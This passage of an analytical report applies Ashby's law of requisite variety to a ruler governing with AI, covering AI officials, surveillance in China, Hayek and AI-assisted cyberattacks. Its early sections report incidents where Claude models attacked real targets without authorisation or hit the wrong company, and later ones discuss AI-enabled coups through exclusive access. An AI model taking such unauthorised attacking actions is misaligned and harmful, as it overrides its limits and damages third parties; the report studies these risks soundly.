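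### Lieutenants and copies

Rulers have always had to supervise subordinates with goals of their own. The delivery company in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* controls its drivers indirectly, by setting routes and targets, offering bonuses for meeting them, and limiting the drivers' discretion. It limits their discretion because a driver with more freedom to deal with problems also has more freedom to work against the company. A union gives the drivers more options, so from the managers' point of view it is a potential source of misalignment. Governors and generals bargain with rulers in much the same way, for money, land, or posts for relatives.

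An AI official has no relatives to favor, which spares the ruler a good deal of supervision. But the ruler also can't use a promotion to win back a wayward AI system, and would have to change its instructions or its training instead.

In return, the ruler can replay an AI system's decisions under different conditions. He can't do this with a general who mutinied, to see whether higher pay would have kept him loyal. To find out why a model had attacked a real target, Anthropic restarted it from a point partway through the incident, changed the evidence in front of it, and checked whether it attacked again. Claude Mythos 5 generally did, until the evidence that the target was real became unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

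The greatest difference from human subordinates is that copies of one AI model can all fail at once. Suppose a ruler has 20 garrisons, and in a crisis each commander has a 5 per cent chance of turning against him. If the commanders decide independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will turn, but only about a one in two billion chance that more than half will. If copies of one AI model command all 20 and act alike, there is a 95 per cent chance that none will turn and a 5 per cent chance that all of them will. On average, one garrison turns in either case. The ruler can survive losing one garrison but not all 20, so he should much prefer the independent commanders.

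Real commanders don't decide independently, because they talk to each other and each is more likely to desert if he expects the others to. But plotting takes time and leaves traces that the police may find, whereas copies of a model can go wrong together without communicating. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong target, a real company that shared its name with a fictional one in the exercise.

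Copies don't always act alike either. In another incident, a research model that Anthropic uses internally stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, but it usually carried on attacking when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same run. A ruler with 20 copies would probably see something between the two extremes, and he has no good way to find out where before a crisis.

The ruler could put different developers' models in different garrisons, much as some rulers have kept rival guard regiments. This should make it less likely that all 20 turn against him at once, although models that learned from similar data may share some faults. But the garrisons have to work together, and systems trained differently may interfere with each other. Buying from five developers also gives him five groups of people to worry about instead of one.

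### The people who build and repair the systems

A ruler depends on AI developers for most of his regulating capacity, as the man in Ashby's example depended on whoever made his voltage stabiliser. Unlike a stabiliser, an AI official might act as if it had views about who should govern. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models an extra stage of training, on documents about how the models should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. If a ruler's inspectors looked only at the final stage of training, they could miss what had shaped his officials' loyalties.

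The ruler will also need people once the systems are running. To investigate its four incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, while its researchers re-ran the models, questioned them and examined their internal activity. It also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic still couldn't identify a single root cause of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

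A ruler needs far fewer engineers for such work than he would need officials to run the country, but each engineer matters more. If 1,000 human tax collectors refuse to work, he loses some revenue. An engineer who can change the model used by every AI tax collector could redirect all the revenue, and the ruler might not notice for months.

The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested could eventually take over part of this work, leaving the ruler fewer engineers to keep loyal. But they improved models by raising scores on tests that people had written, and there is no public test of loyalty to a particular ruler. He could write some of the questions himself, but he would need the same skills as the engineers he was trying to replace to tell whether a high-scoring AI system was loyal or had only learned to pass.

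## How AI changes the variety of the society being governed

So far this report has treated the country's disturbances as fixed, so the ruler has had to find enough capacity to deal with them. But in Ashby's law, V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R), a ruler can change both terms on the right. Removing one bit from the disturbances lowers the minimum variety of outcomes by exactly as much as adding one bit to the responses, and may be easier. AI can help a ruler reduce the variety of disturbances, but it can also make the country harder to govern because other people have AI too.

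### Standard measures, bans and cameras

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), described how governments rearranged people and places so that officials could count, tax and conscript them, a result he called *legibility*. Farmers, for example, used to describe a field by how many days it took to plough. Another farmer could learn a good deal from this, but a tax collector could not compare it with anything in the next valley. If each of 1,000 villages measures ten goods in its own way, and each measure can have any of 16 sizes, officials in the capital need 40,000 bits just to interpret the villages' accounts, whereas with standard measures they need none.

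In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered people to take permanent surnames from a catalogue, and in some towns nearly all the new surnames began with the same letter. The surnames helped distant officials identify people whom their neighbours could already tell apart, but they did not make anyone's behavior less varied.

AI may reduce the need for both kinds of standardisation. Facial recognition can identify a person who has no surname, and a language model can convert accounts kept in a village's own units into standard ones. The governments Scott studied had to simplify a society before they could keep track of it, but a ruler with AI could simplify it less.

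A ruler can also forbid things. Beer counted rules among the attenuators, because they reduce the variety a ruler has to deal with. If no lorry may drive at night, the police can stop every lorry they see after dark without finding out what it is carrying, but the rule also stops bakeries from delivering at night. Beer's extreme example was shooting the cat, which removes the need to control it but also any benefit of having it. Rulers have similarly shut down newspapers and banned opposition parties.

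Surveillance can reduce variety without a ban on every act, because people who expect to be caught may not try. Surveillance lowers their effective variety but not their intrinsic variety, so the old behavior can return when the cameras fail.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, measured how well this works. They compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 of those contracts with firms that make facial-recognition AI. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

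Unrest led the police to buy more. When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is hard to tell whether the AI works because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and his colleagues used the weather, which the police do not control, to get around this problem. On a day when unrest breaks out somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder help to predict whether it will also break out in a given prefecture. They then tested whether the same weather that favours unrest led to less of it in places where the police already had more AI.

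Police AI weakened the link between favourable weather and unrest. In prefectures with an average amount of police AI, one standard deviation more of favourable weather was associated with about 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. One standard deviation more police AI reduced that figure by a quarter, to about 0.69. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the combination reduced it by at least half, although cameras without the AI made no clear difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference either, which counts against the idea that prefectures with more AI are simply better run.

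The estimate is less secure than these figures make it look. In the simplest version of the analysis, the one-quarter reduction only just passes a lenient statistical test. Although the weather was close to random, the police did not buy AI and cameras at random. In average weather, prefectures with more of both together had *more* unrest, probably because the police had bought them in anticipation of it. The data come from news reports, so a police force that got better at keeping protests out of the news would seem to have prevented them. Censorship is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and their data stop in 2020, before language models could read everyone's messages.

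Two secondary results matter for a ruler who wants to depend on fewer people. A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. The cameras replaced some patrols, but people still had to deal with what the cameras found. Firms that won a contract after unrest also produced about ten (roughly 49 per cent) more software products over the next two years, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. Spending on repression can therefore help fund better tools for it, though the study covers only facial-recognition firms and cannot show whether other kinds of research lost money or staff as a result.

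### What the ruler loses with the variety

Scott's best-known example of the harm comes from forestry. In the late 18th century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began replacing mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce. A forester could now estimate the timber from a table, and unskilled crews could follow simple instructions. The first crop did very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Later crops did worse, with losses of perhaps 20 to 30 per cent, and trees of one species and age were vulnerable to storms and insects. Foresters then had to replace by hand some of what they had cleared away, hanging nesting boxes for birds and bringing in ant colonies, which village schoolchildren looked after.

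The damage took about a century to become obvious. A ruler could therefore simplify a country, see every indicator improve, and die before the harm was apparent.

The same thing can happen to a country's ability to solve new problems. Suppose a new crop disease appears, and any one idea for dealing with it has a 1 per cent chance of working. If 1,000 towns each try a different idea, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the others can copy it. If all the towns have to follow the capital's single idea, the chance is 1 per cent. Real ideas overlap, so the true gap is smaller. But a ruler who has punished towns for departing from instructions will have few experiments to learn from when a new problem makes his standing orders useless.

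Deterring protests may also deprive the ruler of early warnings. The capital can learn from a small protest about unpaid wages that a factory is in trouble, and perhaps that the governor has hidden it. Beraja and colleagues cite Lorentzen's argument that press reports of local unrest help China's central government for this reason. If the ruler deters the protest, the wages stay unpaid and the capital loses this sign of the problem. Whether that serves the ruler depends on his goal, since deterrence is enough if he only wants quiet streets in the short term.

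### Hayek's argument and the computer

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for leaving local variety alone in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He thought the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. It consists largely of facts about particular, temporary circumstances, such as which ship is leaving half empty or which machine is standing idle. Statistics cannot convey these facts to a planner, because compiling statistics means ignoring small differences between cases, which are often what matters.

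Prices spare people from having to know most of what happens in an economy. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and everyone who uses tin starts to economise. Hardly any of them know the cause, and they don't need to. In Ashby's terms, the price is an extremely good attenuator, reducing many events around the world to the one number a tin user has to respond to.

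The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1967 that the market was a slow, old-fashioned calculating device, and that a computer could now solve the planner's equations almost at once. This answers the objection that the equations are too hard to solve, but Hayek's main point in 1945 was about the difficulty of obtaining the facts, such as which ships are sailing half empty, and a faster computer does not supply them.

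AI is a stronger reply to Hayek than Lange's. It can read shipping records, photographs and messages that never fitted into a statistical table. An AI official at the port can also notice the half-empty ship and fill it without sending the facts to the capital, taking the place of Hayek's "man on the spot". This makes Hayek's argument much weaker for knowledge that somebody has recorded or that a camera can see.

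AI helps much less with knowledge that does not exist yet. A shopkeeper finds out whether people want a new kind of bread by baking some and losing money if they don't. No AI can read the result from the records before someone has tried it. Hayek stressed this in his later work, describing competition as a way of discovering things. People also have reasons to hide what they know from a ruler who might tax or punish them for it. The prices an AI planner would learn from are informative only because people were free to refuse them. If the ruler fixes every price, the records will mostly show what the ruler decided.

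### Disturbances that somebody chooses

Rebels, smugglers and foreign intelligence services study a government's plans, and this changes how much variety a ruler needs. Suppose there are 64 equally likely kinds of crisis and the ruler can settle 60 of them. If the crisis arises by chance, as a drought does, he fails about 6 per cent of the time. An opponent who knows which four he can't handle will choose one of those, and the ruler will fail every time.

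An opponent can also destroy the constraints that a ruler with limited capacity relies on. For example, a smuggler who learns that the customs office checks the north road on Mondays will use the south road that day.

Acting at random can help a ruler against an opponent like this, but not against a drought. If the ruler can guard only 100 of 1,000 bridges and always guards the same ones, a saboteur who knows which they are can avoid the guards. If the ruler picks a new 100 at random every night, the saboteur has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a guard each time he attacks a bridge.

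AI makes it easier to search for gaps in a ruler's control. If each attempt to break into a system has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a person who makes ten independent attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of getting in, while a program that makes 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance. Law-abiding firms search for gaps too, such as cases that a new tax doesn't cover, and AI could give small firms the kind of help that only large ones used to be able to buy.

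### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Computer security provides an example. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined cheap AI models, which anyone can download, with software meant for testing an organisation's defences. In one case, a hacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told the AI to find a way in, without saying how. The AI found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The hacker was relying on supplementation, as a ruler with AI officials would.

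Governments are among the targets of attackers who use AI. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports the British prime minister's statement that attackers used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's state pensions. The article also describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which had seen breaches rise by 30 to 100 per cent. Some of them were turning victims away because they had no capacity left. The sample is small and the companies sell security, but their lack of capacity is an example of a shortage of variety in a business.

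Yet the NCSC also judged that good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses were new. The tools were fast, cheap and persistent, and they searched exhaustively, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So the number of attacks had risen much more than their variety. A repaired flaw is like the tortoise's shell, because it stops everyone who would have used that flaw. In the example above, repairs that cut each attempt's chance of success to one in 10,000 would reduce the program's overall chance from 63 per cent to under 10 per cent.

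This is reassuring only if organisations make the repairs, and many had left these weaknesses open for years. The attacks may also become more inventive. Two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no planted flaw. Afterwards, on 1 December, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes the advice). This is attenuation again, with its usual drawback. If a pensions office takes a service offline to make it harder to attack, people will also find it harder to use.

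AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws faster, and the Linux project alone fixed more than 1,000 in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely for now. An attacker's program gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in has worked, and it can try again if it fails. A defender's program gets no such clear feedback, and it acts on systems that people are using, so a mistake can cause the shutdown it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A ruler who answers to nobody could skip that step, but his AI could still cut off the water supply by shutting down the wrong pump.

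### Two hundred pages about a complaint

People can overload a government without wanting to harm it. British public bodies now receive large numbers of complaints and requests written with AI, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Guardian. A group of local government lawyers said that most complaints were ten times as long as before, and the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. A caseworker for a member of parliament thought AI had played some part in half of the office's email. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in a year, although that was only 5 per cent above its previous peak.

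A message can become ten times longer without carrying ten times the variety. A complaint about a missed bin collection describes the same problem in 200 pages as in two lines, but the long version uses far more of the reader's channel capacity. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, notes in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI-written requests can be so long and repetitive that it is hard to identify what the person wants, and that some cite legal decisions that don't exist. It adds that officials must still answer any request that meets the legal requirements. Newport City Council in Wales said the volume of AI-assisted messages it receives is "only growing", and Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, describes the worry that they will obscure the important issues.

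Some of the new letters do carry new information. Writing a formal complaint used to take time, confidence and some knowledge of the rules, so many people with a real problem never wrote. That effort was an unplanned attenuator, and it filtered people more by education than by how badly they needed help. AI has removed much of the effort, so the council now hears from people it used to miss, though their complaints are mixed with a great deal of padding.

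Some public bodies have reduced the variety of the letters they receive by setting word limits or requiring a template. Wiltshire Council is considering AI that would increase the variety its staff can handle by summarising long emails and drafting first replies. A ruler could ignore the letters, since no law would force him to answer, but he would miss any warnings they contain.

### Who has which systems

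Suppose AI gives a ruler eight times as many useful responses and gives his opponents eight times as many kinds of attack, each of which needs its own response. V(D) and V(R) both rise by 3 bits, so the minimum variety of outcomes doesn't change. If only the ruler has the AI, the minimum falls by up to 3 bits, and if only his opponents have it, the minimum rises by 3 bits.

A ruler would therefore like to keep the best systems for himself, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat such exclusive access as one of the main routes to seizing power in their report on AI-enabled coups. Exclusive access would be hard to maintain. According to Johnson, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that hackers do well with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, and a ruler's laws don't bind a foreign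 intelligence service. This might not matter if the ruler's systems were far enough ahead to find and repair every flaw that the older models can exploit.

Keeping AI from the public also leaves the ruler with more problems to handle. Most people would use AI to solve problems of their own, such as finding a cheaper supplier or working out why a pump has failed, and those problems would then never reach the government. A ban would take that help away from law-abiding people first, while smugglers kept using copies from abroad.

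It also matters which parts of the state have good AI systems. If a ruler gives the strongest AI to his police and leaves the waterworks on ten-year-old software, the waterworks become an obvious target for saboteurs.
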